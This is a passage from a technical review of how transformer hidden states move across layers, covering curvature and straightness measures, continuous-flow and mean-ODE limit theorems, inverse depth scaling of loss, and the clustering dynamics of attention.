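$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{L}{\left\lVert \sum_{l} v_l / \lVert v_l \rVert \right\rVert}.$$

The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones, so training straightens paths in a way that growth in length cannot explain. Trained paths are still far from straight. A path whose steps were all at right angles to each other would score $\sqrt{L}$, which is 6.54 for a model of about 43 layers. At that depth, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.03 between pairs of steps, or an angle of about 88 degrees.

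He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, compared tokens in English stories processed by Qwen3-4B. Both the length-to-chord ratio and the average turn across layers fell at the last word of a sentence and recovered afterwards. Hidden states generally grow with depth for every token, so this growth can't by itself explain a difference between words, but the states of sentence-final words could still grow by a different amount from those of other words.

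Successive steps in independent random directions differ by 90 degrees on average. If we shuffle the states of a path, the typical angle between successive steps is 120 degrees, because each step ends at a random state and the next step starts from it. A path of independent random steps will therefore look smoother than its own shuffled version, so looking smoother than a shuffled path is not enough to show that layers approximate a continuous flow.

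### Coordinates and scale

Most of these measures survive a rotation of activation space, but they respond differently to scale.

| Measure | Rotating the axes | Making the whole path ten times larger | States and steps that grow with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, path length | no change | ten times larger | speed rises; late layers dominate the length |
| Angle between states | no change | no change | falls if states grow faster than steps |
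| Angle between steps | no change | no change | no effect from step length alone |
| Length-to-chord ratio | no change | no change | late layers dominate |
| Line-shape score | no change | no change | no effect from step length alone |
| Curvature $\kappa$ | no change | ten times smaller | falls with depth |
| Correlation or rotations of one coordinate | changes | no change | little effect if growth is gradual |

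Stretching some axes more than others changes everything in the table except the last row. Moving the origin changes only the angle between states. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (10, 10) to both reduces the angle between them to 5.5 degrees. A large component that all layers share can therefore make states look almost parallel even when the rest of the vector changes completely.

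### Curved Inference

In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) asked whether emotionally or morally loaded wording bends the path more than neutral wording. The study ran 20 sets of prompts through Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. In one set, the neutral sentence advises someone to practise a presentation "repeatedly", and the variants replace that word with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately".

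Manson measures lengths and angles after multiplying by the unembedding matrix $U$, so that two vectors $u$ and $w$ have the inner product $\langle u, w\rangle_G = u^\top U^\top U w$. Distances then reflect changes in the scores of vocabulary entries. "Salience" is the speed in these coordinates, and curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert a \rVert_G^2 \lVert v \rVert_G^2 - \langle a, v \rangle_G^2}}{\lVert v \rVert_G^3},$$

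where $v$ and $a$ are the velocity and acceleration, estimated from three neighbouring layers. Tying the coordinates to the output is a sensible idea, but the match is loose. Raising all scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged and still counts as movement: with 100,000 vocabulary entries, a rise of 1 in each is a distance of 316. The measure also skips the final normalisation, so growth in length passes straight through.

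The average curvature was about 2,000 times as high in LLaMA (0.074) as in Gemma (0.000037). Manson concludes that LLaMA's path bends strongly and Gemma's only mildly. But enlarging a path reduces its curvature in proportion, and Gemma's path is much larger. The changes in speed between neutral and loaded prompts were 400 to 600 times as large in Gemma as in LLaMA, which suggests that scale accounts for most of the gap in curvature.

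The same issue affects two other findings. Across prompts, speed and curvature had a correlation of −0.56 in Gemma and −0.89 in LLaMA, which Manson interprets as a possible trade-off between moving far and changing direction. But a curvature measure that divides by distance tends to produce a negative correlation anyway. LLaMA's curvature also peaks around layer 3, which is hard to interpret because early steps are typically shorter than late ones.

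Manson compared moderate and strong variants of loaded wording. In LLaMA, strong positive wording changed both curvature (0.0085 against 0.0063, $p = 0.006$) and speed (11.1 against 7.4, $p = 0.016$) more than moderate positive wording did. The other six comparisons, covering negative wording in LLaMA and both positive and negative wording in Gemma, showed no significant difference. Any change of word alters the path, so these differences need a comparison with neutral synonyms. Manson acknowledges that the study lacks this control, as well as controls using scrambled prompts and random weights.

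An earlier version placed LLaMA's bending late in the network. It relied on UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. Manson withdrew that result after finding that the median correlation between the angles in the drawings and the true angles was only 0.47 in Gemma and −0.25 in LLaMA.

### Do harder prompts take more winding paths?

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compared types of task in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote 150 short prompts in five groups of 30. For most prompts, they averaged the states of all tokens at each layer to get a single path. Their "curvature" is the average angle $\phi$ between successive steps, so overall scale does not affect it.

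| Prompts | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.78 rad (45°) | 0.83 rad (48°) | 0.71 rad (41°) |
| Small changes of wording | 0.31 rad (18°) | 0.29 rad (17°) | 0.27 rad (15°) |

Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 radians. In untrained copies of the models, the groups differed by less than 0.05 radians. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects how much computation a prompt requires.

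Averaging over tokens is another possible explanation. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found single activations more than 3,000 times the mean, and *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the direction of the first token's state hardly changes after an early layer in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Suppose the first token has a state of length 1,000 and nine others have states of length 10. The first contributes 100 to the average and the other nine together contribute at most 9, so the averaged path mostly follows a token whose direction barely changes. With more words, the first token would have less influence on the average. Pandey and colleagues do not report matching the groups for text length, and for one-word concepts they used a single token's state instead of an average. The untrained-model control doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained model may not have such extreme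 activations.

Their shuffled-layer control is weak for a different reason. They report that related prompts move closer together with depth relative to unrelated ones, and that this trend vanishes when they shuffle the layers. But they compute closeness separately at each layer, so shuffling only reorders the values and would destroy any trend with depth. The control with random category labels is more informative, because it reduced the peak of their closeness index from 0.41–0.58 to about 0.02.

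Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle and 0.60 to 0.70 at the end, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B it rose with depth. The late drop in GPT-2 may be partly an artefact of the Hugging Face library, which, for these model families, returns the last state after the final normalisation and so adds a change that no layer made.

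A more serious doubt is whether some of the data were measured at all. Pandey and colleagues report that the two meanings of words such as "bank" separate with depth, from a distance of 0.11 to 0.67 in GPT-2. The figure's caption gives almost the same values, 0.103 and 0.666, but attributes the ratio between them to "mock data". The other numbers therefore need a rerun before anyone builds on them. This would be easy because the code is public and extracting all the hidden states takes less than four hours on one consumer graphics card.

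## Whether the layers approximate a continuous flow

In the trained models that Aubry and colleagues measured, the directions of two steps on the same path differed by about 88 degrees on average, so the paths are far from smooth curves. But any path with only 33 points has corners. Whether a continuous-depth limit exists depends on how those corners change across a family of networks as the number of layers $L$ grows, so measurements on a single network can't establish it.

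### Small steps that agree in direction

Suppose a smooth curve $h(s)$ runs from $s=0$ to $s=1$, and a network with $L$ layers visits evenly spaced points on it. Each step is then

$$h\big(\tfrac{l+1}{L}\big) - h\big(\tfrac{l}{L}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{L}\, h'\big(\tfrac{l}{L}\big),$$

so twice as many layers take steps half as long. Neighbouring steps differ by only about $h''/L^2$, which is smaller than the steps themselves by a factor of $L$, so their directions agree better and better. On a quarter circle of radius 1, ten layers take steps of length 0.157 and turn by 9 degrees from one step to the next. Thirty layers take steps of length 0.052 and turn by 3 degrees.

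Steps can shrink without neighbouring steps pointing in similar directions. For example, steps that alternate between $(1, 1)/L$ and $(1, -1)/L$ shrink as $1/L$, but neighbouring steps stay at right angles however many layers there are. The zigzag stays within $1/L$ of a straight line, so the positions converge to smooth motion even though the step directions do not. Real language models resemble the zigzag more than the quarter circle.

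### What the convergence theorems assume

Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, proves a "Transformer Flow Approximation Theorem". Let every layer apply the same function $f$, scaled by the number of layers:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{1}{L} f(x_n).$$

Let $f$ also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that two inputs a distance $r$ apart have outputs at most $Kr$ apart for some constant $K$. The path then converges to the solution of $dx/dt = f(x)$ as $L$ grows, and the gap between them is at most a constant divided by $L$. This is the textbook guarantee for Euler's method, applied to a function with an attention part and an MLP part.

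An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer and no factor of $1/L$. We can insert the factor by calling $L f_l$ the velocity, but this velocity stays bounded only if training makes each layer's output smaller in deeper models. The theorem's $f$ also takes a single vector, so attention has no other tokens to draw on. Fein-Ashley tested the predictions on synthetic systems, such as a linear equation in ten dimensions, not on a trained transformer.

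*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* keeps the factor of $1/L$ but gives each layer its own function. It compares the network with a flow whose velocity equals $f_0, f_1, \dots$ at the times of the layers and changes smoothly in between. The discretisation error, which is the gap between the two, satisfies

$$\lVert h_l - h(l/L) \rVert \le \frac{e^K - 1}{2K} \cdot \frac{C_L}{L},$$

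where $C_L$ is the greatest acceleration along the flow. A straight step of duration $1/L$ misses a path with this acceleration by at most $C_L/(2L^2)$, and $L$ such misses add up to at most $C_L/(2L)$. The remaining factor, $(e^K-1)/K$, allows for later layers amplifying the early misses.

Dividing by $L$ helps only if $C_L$ stays bounded. The acceleration includes the rate at which the layer function changes with depth, roughly $L(f_{l+1} - f_l)$. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount as $L$ increases, $C_L$ grows in proportion to $L$ and the bound does not shrink.

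The paper gives an example of an $L$-layer network in which each layer squares its single weight and adds $1/L$ of this output to the state. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, so the network adds 1 in total. A flow whose weight changes linearly between 1 and −1 adds only 1/3, because the weight passes through zero. The gap between the flow and the network is therefore 2/3 at any depth. But it disappears if we interpolate the layers' outputs instead of their weights, because every output is 1.

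The same paper proves that gradient descent preserves smoothness across layers when the layers are linear, the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start with nearly equal weights. Practitioners usually draw each layer's initial weights independently, which violates the last condition. Great depth did not guarantee smoothness in the paper's experiments either. Two networks with 300 layers learned the one-dimensional functions $x^2/2$ and $-x^2/2$, and paths crossed in the network that learned $-x^2/2$. Paths that follow a velocity field cannot cross in one dimension, because two points at the same place and time would have the same velocity and move together from then on.

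### Random layers with a smooth average

Independent initial weights don't rule out a continuous limit altogether. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studies residual networks with $M$ units per layer, where a unit can be a neuron or an attention head:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{LM} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi(h_l, z_{j,l}).$$

The weights $z_{j,l}$ start as independent random draws, so neighbouring layers differ as much as any other two. Chizat proves that after a fixed number of training steps, the hidden states are nevertheless close to the solution of

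$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h, Z(s))\big],$$

where the average is over the distribution of weights at depth $s$. With high probability the gap is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The first term is the usual Euler error, and the second is the error from using $LM$ random units in place of the full average. Even with one unit per layer, a deep enough network has many layers within a short stretch of depth, and their differences average out. Chizat calls the limit a Neural Mean ODE.

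The limit depends on how the layers are scaled. If the random parts of the steps shrink only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, they don't average out, and the limit is a stochastic differential equation with continuous but jagged paths.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, extend the result to hidden states whose dimension $D$ also grows. Their error is of order

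$$\frac{1}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

For a network with 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and an MLP 3.5 times as wide as the state, these terms are small, about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.02. But the constant multiplying them grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps, so the bound guarantees nothing about a fully trained language model. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026), a sequel by the same three mathematicians, removes the requirement that $M$ grow at least as fast as $D$, using an argument that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found in one prompt. The sequel still covers only a bounded number of training steps.

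Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, study networks trained with AdamW, the algorithm used to train most large language models. These networks have attention, and their flow moves all the tokens of a text together. With $H$ attention heads per layer, they prove that the error between the network and the flow is of order $L^{-1} + L^{-1/3}H^{-1/2}$, with constants that don't depend on the number of tokens. But their networks have no MLPs, no normalisation and no mask on later tokens, and they too divide each step by $L$. The architecture of an ordinary transformer doesn't impose this scaling, so only measurements can show whether training produces it.

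### Step sizes and loss in trained language models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared three ideas about how language models use their layers. In compositional assembly, successive layers build increasingly abstract representations. In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth flow in small steps. In ensemble averaging, many layers make noisy estimates of the same change, and much of the noise cancels when the residual stream adds the estimates together.

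Liu and colleagues passed about two million tokens of web text through Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and measured the angles between successive hidden states. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens followed roughly the same pattern, turning by around 0.45 radians (26 degrees) in each of the middle layers. The other 0.4% stopped turning early, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. Under compositional assembly, simple inputs would instead finish early while complex ones kept changing.

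Across the Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly as $1/L$, the step size that a continuous limit requires. However, the deeper models also tend to be wider, so depth may not explain all of the decrease.

The directions of the steps don't fit a smooth flow nearly as well, because neighbouring steps were almost perpendicular. The size of the turns also suggests that much of the motion doesn't accumulate. If all 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m turned the state by 26 degrees in the same plane and direction, the state would make more than one and a half full rotations. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in two other model families, Qwen-2.5 and OPT.

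They also examined how depth affects the loss, which is the prediction error that training minimises. For this they used data from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study that trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{constant},$$

where $m$ is the width of the model and $D$ now stands for the number of training tokens. The fit used 203 data points, after they had excluded the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

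The formula's average error is only 0.4%, but this exponent is hard to measure because wider Chinchilla models are usually deeper too, which makes the effects of width and depth difficult to separate. The original fit gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, they got an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That spread is fifteen times smaller than the original fit's error, and the average is almost ten of these standard deviations below 1.2. The two estimates of uncertainty can't both be right, so ±0.3 is the safer one to use.

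In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore fitted both Pythia and Chinchilla with the depth exponent fixed at 1. They concede that the Pythia models span too small a range of sizes for strong conclusions about width and depth. A good fit with a fixed exponent shows that 1 is compatible with the data, but letting the exponent vary would be a stronger test.

### Where the exponents come from

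If the final hidden state misses its ideal position by a small error, the extra loss grows with the square of that error, because the loss has its minimum, and so zero slope, at the ideal position. We therefore need to know how the final error depends on $L$.

For a smooth flow, each layer covers a time of $1/L$. During this time the true velocity changes by an amount of order $1/L$, but the layer uses a single velocity throughout. Its error is the error in velocity multiplied by the time, or $1/L^2$. There are two ways in which the errors of $L$ layers can add up:

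- If they all point the same way, the total is $L \times 1/L^2 = 1/L$, and the extra loss falls as $1/L^2$.
- If they are independent, their variances add, so the total is $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$, and the extra loss falls as $1/L^3$.

Liu and colleagues predict an exponent of 3 because they regard errors as typically independent across layers. That independence isn't obvious, because the plain Euler errors on a smooth path are about $h''/(2L^2)$ and point in nearly the same direction in neighbouring layers. A trained network can perhaps adjust its layers to cancel the shared part of these errors.

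Ensemble averaging starts from a different target. Each layer estimates the whole change $F$ that the layers have to make together, with its own error $e_l$, and contributes $1/L$ of its estimate:

$$h_L - h_0 = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (F + e_l) = F + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} e_l.$$

If the errors are independent and have a typical size $e$, their sum is about $\sqrt{L}\,e$. Dividing by $L$ leaves an error of $e/\sqrt{L}$, so the extra loss falls as $1/L$ and the exponent is 1.

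The steps shrink as $1/L$ in both cases. A smooth flow has steps of $v/L$, and an ensemble has steps of $(F + e_l)/L$, so measuring how step size depends on depth can't tell them apart. The angle between neighbouring steps is more informative. In a smooth flow it goes to zero as layers are added, whereas in an ensemble with independent errors its cosine is about

$$\frac{\lVert F \rVert^2}{\lVert F \rVert^2 + e^2},$$

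which doesn't depend on $L$. If the errors are three times as large as the shared part, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees at any depth. Some shared part is necessary, because steps of size $1/L$ in completely independent directions would together move the state by only about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and very deep networks would hardly change it at all.

### Students of smooth and random teachers

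To check these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained small student networks to imitate teacher networks with known inner workings. The teachers had 128 layers and the students had between 6 and 48. All the networks had 32-dimensional states, and their layers had normalisation and an MLP but no attention. Some teachers had the same weights in every layer, which gives a nearly smooth flow. Others had independent random weights in each layer, so their states followed something like a random walk.

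They also trained students with a more accurate numerical scheme, in which each layer estimates the state halfway through its step and uses that estimate to compute the full step. For a smooth flow, this reduces the error of one layer to $1/L^3$. The loss should then fall as $1/L^4$ if the layers' errors point in the same direction, or as $1/L^5$ if they are independent. If the layers act as an ensemble instead, the scheme shouldn't reduce the loss.

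| Teacher | Exponent for ordinary students | Exponent for students with a halfway estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer | about 3 | about 4 |
| Independent weights in every layer | about 1 | about 1 |

The better scheme helped only where there was a smooth flow, which is good evidence that the two kinds of student work differently. Liu and colleagues suggest that the exponent stopped at 4 instead of 5 because the deepest students hadn't finished training. But 4 is also the exponent predicted for errors that line up, so the assumption of independent errors is less secure than the match at 3 suggests.

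The Chinchilla exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is consistent with 1 and six standard errors below 3. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and the nearly perpendicular steps that language models mostly use ensemble averaging. However, if errors line up, a smooth flow would give an exponent of 2, which is only 2.7 standard errors from the measured value.

### Other routes to the same exponent

A smooth flow also gives an exponent near 1 if its layers are not fully trained. Each layer's velocity is then wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink with $L$, so each layer contributes an error of order $1/L$, and independent errors of this size again add up to order $1/\sqrt{L}$. Liu and colleagues found that the students of smooth teachers had an exponent near 1 early in training, which later rose to 3. When the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, as they often are for the next word of a text,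 training was so slow that the exponent was still near 1 when training ended.

They reply that the Chinchilla formula has a separate term for the amount of training data, so its depth term should describe what remains after training. This works only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, none of which depends on both depth and training. They proposed that form from earlier results and didn't derive it.

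Large angles between neighbouring steps in a language model are also weaker evidence against a smooth flow than they may seem. Students of smooth teachers had smaller angles than students of random teachers, but their angles were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues mention limited training and symmetries in the network as possible reasons.

They acknowledge that they can't exclude other mechanisms with the same signatures. A follow-up by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, makes the averaging explicit in a toy model. If the output is the average of $L$ predictions, its squared error contains $L$ squares, with average $A$, and $L(L-1)$ products of different predictions' errors, with average $C$. This gives exactly

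$$\text{loss} = \frac{LA + L(L-1)C}{L^2} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}.$$

$C$ is the error that the predictions share, which averaging can't remove. In a task where attention had to find the two context tokens most similar to a query and average their labels, both $A$ and $C$ settled to constants as depth increased, so the remaining loss fell as $1/L$. But the main version of this model has averaging built in, because every layer reads the same unchanged context. Peng and colleagues also report signs of an exponent near 1 after relaxing several of their simplifications.

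With the softmax and other nonlinearities removed, the loss on an easier task still fell as a power of depth, but the exponent depended on how the data's variance was distributed across directions. An exponent near 1 can therefore arise without an ensemble if the variance has the right distribution.

Averaging may also take place within groups of layers that have different functions. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one hidden state at a time from a clean run. This recovered the answer "Seattle" when the restored state was at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group. They interpret the fluctuating recovery within each group as a sign of noisy, redundant layers. But the residual stream carries a restored state forward, so a single layer's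 computation could also produce recovery over a wide range of later layers. The evidence comes from one prompt in one model, since the five smaller Pythia models assigned "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise.

The first and last layers fit neither averaging nor a smooth flow. In Pythia, they rotated the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees regardless of model depth. Part of the last layer's rotation may come from the final normalisation, as in Pandey and colleagues' measurements of GPT-2. When Liu and colleagues counted only the other $L-2$ layers, the Chinchilla exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to 1.

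### What a flow can mean without a smooth path

Ensemble averaging and a continuous limit are compatible. In Chizat's theorem, each layer keeps its own random part, and only the average over many layers follows a differential equation. The sampling error is $1/\sqrt{LM}$, so at fixed width its square is proportional to $1/L$. If the loss grows with the square of this error, the network has the same depth exponent as an ensemble, and its steps can also shrink as $1/L$ while neighbouring steps are nearly perpendicular. The measurements in language models are therefore evidence against a path that is smooth from layer to layer, but not against a smooth average motion.

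One could look for that average motion by adding up the steps within blocks of neighbouring layers and checking whether the directions of successive blocks agree better in deeper models. Present models may be too shallow for this. When the layer-specific part of a step is three times as large as the shared part, averaging nine layers makes the two equal. At the average cosine of about 0.03 in Aubry and colleagues' models, it would take about 32 layers, the entire depth of Llama 3.1 8B. A velocity estimated from one token's path may therefore be mostly layer-specific motion. Averaging over many tokens can't turn this into a smooth function of depth if a layer pushes them all in the same direction.

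We can also give up continuous time and use a separate field for each layer. A trained layer's weights are fixed, so its contribution isn't random, even if it differs greatly from its neighbours' contributions. Dhor and Chen's separate linear models are an example, and they predicted new data better than one model for all depths. Separate fields describe real steps of the network, but a velocity halfway between layers 5 and 6 depends on how we choose to interpolate. We also need separate evidence for properties of differential equations, such as the rule that different states never merge. A learned flow that replaces a block of layers only has to take states from the block's input to its output, so it can follow a smooth path even where the original layers did not.

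## Tokens as interacting particles that cluster

Attention has an explicit formula, so we can derive a velocity field from it instead of fitting one to recorded paths. The theory treats tokens as particles that attract one another. It usually leaves out the MLP and assumes that every layer has the same weights. Its main prediction is that the tokens gather in clusters.

### The attention equation

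Geshkovski and colleagues keep each token's state $x_i$ on the unit sphere, so that it always has length 1. In a text of $n$ tokens, token $i$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle Qx_i,\, Kx_j\rangle}\, V x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta \langle Qx_i,\, Kx_k\rangle}.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value matrices, and the exponential divided by $Z_i$ is the softmax weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$. $\beta$ controls how selective attention is: at $\beta = 0$ every token gets the same weight, and at large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the best match. The projection $P_x y = y - \langle x, y\rangle x$ removes the component of the motion $y$ along the state $x$. This keeps the state's length at 1 and stands in for Post-LN normalisation.

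Most of the theorems assume that $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the identity matrix. Each token then attends most to the tokens that point in a similar direction, and moves towards them.

### From tokens to a distribution

Without a mask, we can replace the sum by an integral over the distribution $\mu$ of the tokens. With identity weights, the velocity at a point $x$ is

$$v[\mu](x) = P_x\left(\frac{\int e^{\beta\langle x, y\rangle}\, y \, d\mu(y)}{\int e^{\beta\langle x, y\rangle}\, d\mu(y)}\right),$$

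and the distribution follows the continuity equation

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial t} + \mathrm{div}\big(\mu \, v[\mu]\big) = 0.$$

Tokens neither appear nor vanish, so the share of them in any region changes only when some cross its boundary. The same equation describes dye carried by a moving liquid, except that the tokens also create the velocity field that moves them. The field therefore changes as the tokens move, even if the weights stay fixed.

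Two tokens at the same point have the same velocity, so they stay together forever. The same argument applied backwards in time shows that separate tokens can't meet in a finite time, so "merging" in this theory means that the distance between them tends to zero.

In *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025) extend the equation to several heads, masked attention and weights that vary with depth. For masked attention they add a coordinate for the token's place in the text, because two tokens at the same point in activation space may attend to different predecessors and move apart. They prove that the equation has exactly one solution from any bounded starting distribution. But they assume that the weights vary continuously with depth, which trained layers may not do, and they leave out normalisation and the MLP.

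### An energy that rises

The theory's main tool is the interaction energy,

$$E[\mu] = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\cos\theta_{XY}}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over two tokens $X$ and $Y$ drawn independently from $\mu$, and $\theta_{XY}$ is the angle between them. The energy is higher when more pairs of tokens point the same way. It has its maximum when all tokens coincide and its minimum when they cover the sphere evenly. With identity weights, Geshkovski and colleagues show that

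$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \int \lVert v[\mu](x)\rVert^2 \, Z(x)\, d\mu(x) \ge 0,$$

where $Z(x)$ is the denominator of $v[\mu](x)$. The energy therefore rises until the tokens stop moving. In physics one would call $-E$ the potential.

That is weaker than saying the tokens follow the gradient of the energy, the direction of steepest ascent. For an ordinary gradient, the pull of token $j$ on token $i$ has to match the pull of $i$ on $j$. The exponential satisfies this, but the softmax divides by $Z_i$, which is larger for a token with many others nearby than for an isolated one. If we replace $Z_i$ with the constant $n$, the motion becomes an exact gradient flow. Much of the literature studies this simpler version, known as unnormalised attention.

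If we keep the softmax, the velocity is the ordinary gradient divided by $Z_i$. Geshkovski and colleagues show that this is also a gradient flow under a metric that depends on $Z_i$. Their result requires $Q^\top K$ to be symmetric and equal to $V$, which nothing in training enforces. If $V$ is minus the identity instead, the energy falls and the tokens repel one another.

### Two tokens

The case of two tokens with identity weights shows why clusters can last. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the tokens, and let $w$ be the weight that each puts on the other:

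$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -2w\sin\theta, \qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta\cos\theta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta\cos\theta}}.$$

Each token puts the remaining weight, $1-w$, on itself, but the projection removes this contribution because the token's own value points along its state. The other token's value has length $\sin\theta$ after projection, and the factor of 2 appears because both tokens move.

At 90 degrees, $w$ is $1/(e^\beta + 1)$, which falls quickly as $\beta$ grows. Integrating the equation gives the time the tokens take to approach each other.

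| $\beta$ | Rate at 90° (radians per unit of time) | Time from 90° to 60° | Time from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | −0.013 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| 10 | −0.00009 | 1,115 | 1,129 |

At $\beta = 5$ the tokens take four fifths of the time to cover the first 30 degrees, and the energy makes only 8% of its total rise during that stretch. The energy is nearly flat there because each token attends almost entirely to itself. The tokens then close the remaining distance quickly.

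A layer that adds its full attention output takes an Euler step of one unit of time. In a model with 32 such layers, the two tokens would nearly merge around layer 18 at $\beta = 5$, but at $\beta = 10$ they would be only about 0.2 degrees closer by the last layer. A theorem about infinite time may therefore have little relevance to a network of realistic depth.

### One cluster in the end

For identity weights, no mask and at least three dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position, at any $\beta \ge 0$. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, traces this result to earlier work on synchronisation and outlines the proof. The tokens follow the gradient of a smooth energy uphill, so they must settle where the gradient is zero. Every such arrangement other than a single cluster is a saddle, where the energy still increases in at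 least one direction, and only exceptional starting positions lead to a saddle. A 2025 proof settled the remaining cases for tokens on a circle.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, but Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens starting in one open hemisphere approach their common point exponentially fast, for any $Q$ and $K$, as long as $V$ is the identity. The hemisphere condition is mild in high dimensions. Any 4,096 linearly independent states in a 4,096-dimensional space share a hemisphere, and 8,192 random states share one with probability exactly one half.

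However, the proof guarantees a rate only of order $e^{-2\beta}/n$, which means tens of millions of units of time for 1,000 tokens at $\beta = 5$. Actual convergence can be much faster, and once the tokens are close together, the distance between them shrinks at a rate that does not depend on $\beta$ or $n$.

In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) remove the dependence on $n$ by studying a continuous distribution of tokens under unnormalised attention. If its average isn't zero and $\beta$ is small enough, the distribution contracts to a point with an error of order $e^{-t/100}$. The proof also covers query and key matrices that vary with depth, if they stay small and change slowly. At $\beta = 100$, however, there is a resting state with more than one cluster, so a continuous distribution can avoid the collapse that almost every finite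 set of tokens undergoes.

### Many clusters in the meantime

Suppose the tokens start in several tight groups that are far apart. According to a theorem that Rigollet reviews, each group first contracts to nearly a point, in a time proportional to $\beta$. The groups then stay almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable.

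After that, the clusters merge pair by pair. In *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025), Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi describe the whole sequence in the limit of large $\beta$. Two clusters at an angle $\theta$ take a time of order $e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}$ to meet, so the closest pair merges first while the others barely move. At $\beta = 10$, this timescale is about 150 times shorter for a pair at 60 degrees than for a pair at 90 degrees. The energy rises in steps, with a long flat stretch before each merger.

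The number of clusters depends on how far a token's attention reaches. At large $\beta$, a token responds mainly to others within about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ radians, which is 18 degrees at $\beta = 10$ and 6 degrees at $\beta = 100$. Accordingly, an analysis of small disturbances to an even distribution of tokens predicts that the number of clusters grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\beta}$. But such counts come from one-dimensional settings, and nobody has derived one for a space with thousands of dimensions.

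These temporary clusters are a more plausible description of language models than the final collapse. If all tokens ended at the same point, the model would predict the same next word at every position. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that a few clusters correspond to a few likely next tokens, but this doesn't fit GPT-style models well, since they compute the prediction at each position from that position's state alone.

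### How normalisation and text length change the pace

Rigollet writes each token as a length $r_i$ times a direction, so that the same description covers both Post-LN and Pre-LN. The direction follows the same attention rule in both, but under Pre-LN its speed is divided by $r_i$, because a step of the same size turns a longer vector less.

Suppose every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity $\rho$, and let $\varepsilon = 1-\rho$. Near the collapsed state, Post-LN gives $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. Under Pre-LN, the attention output has a length close to 1 and points along the token's hidden state, so the length $r$ of that state grows roughly as $t$. This gives $d\varepsilon/dt = -2\varepsilon/t$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks only as $1/t^2$. After 32 units of time, $e^{-2t}$ is below $10^{-27}$, while $1/t^2$ is still about 0.001. Later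 layers of trained models write larger vectors, though, which partly offsets this slowdown.

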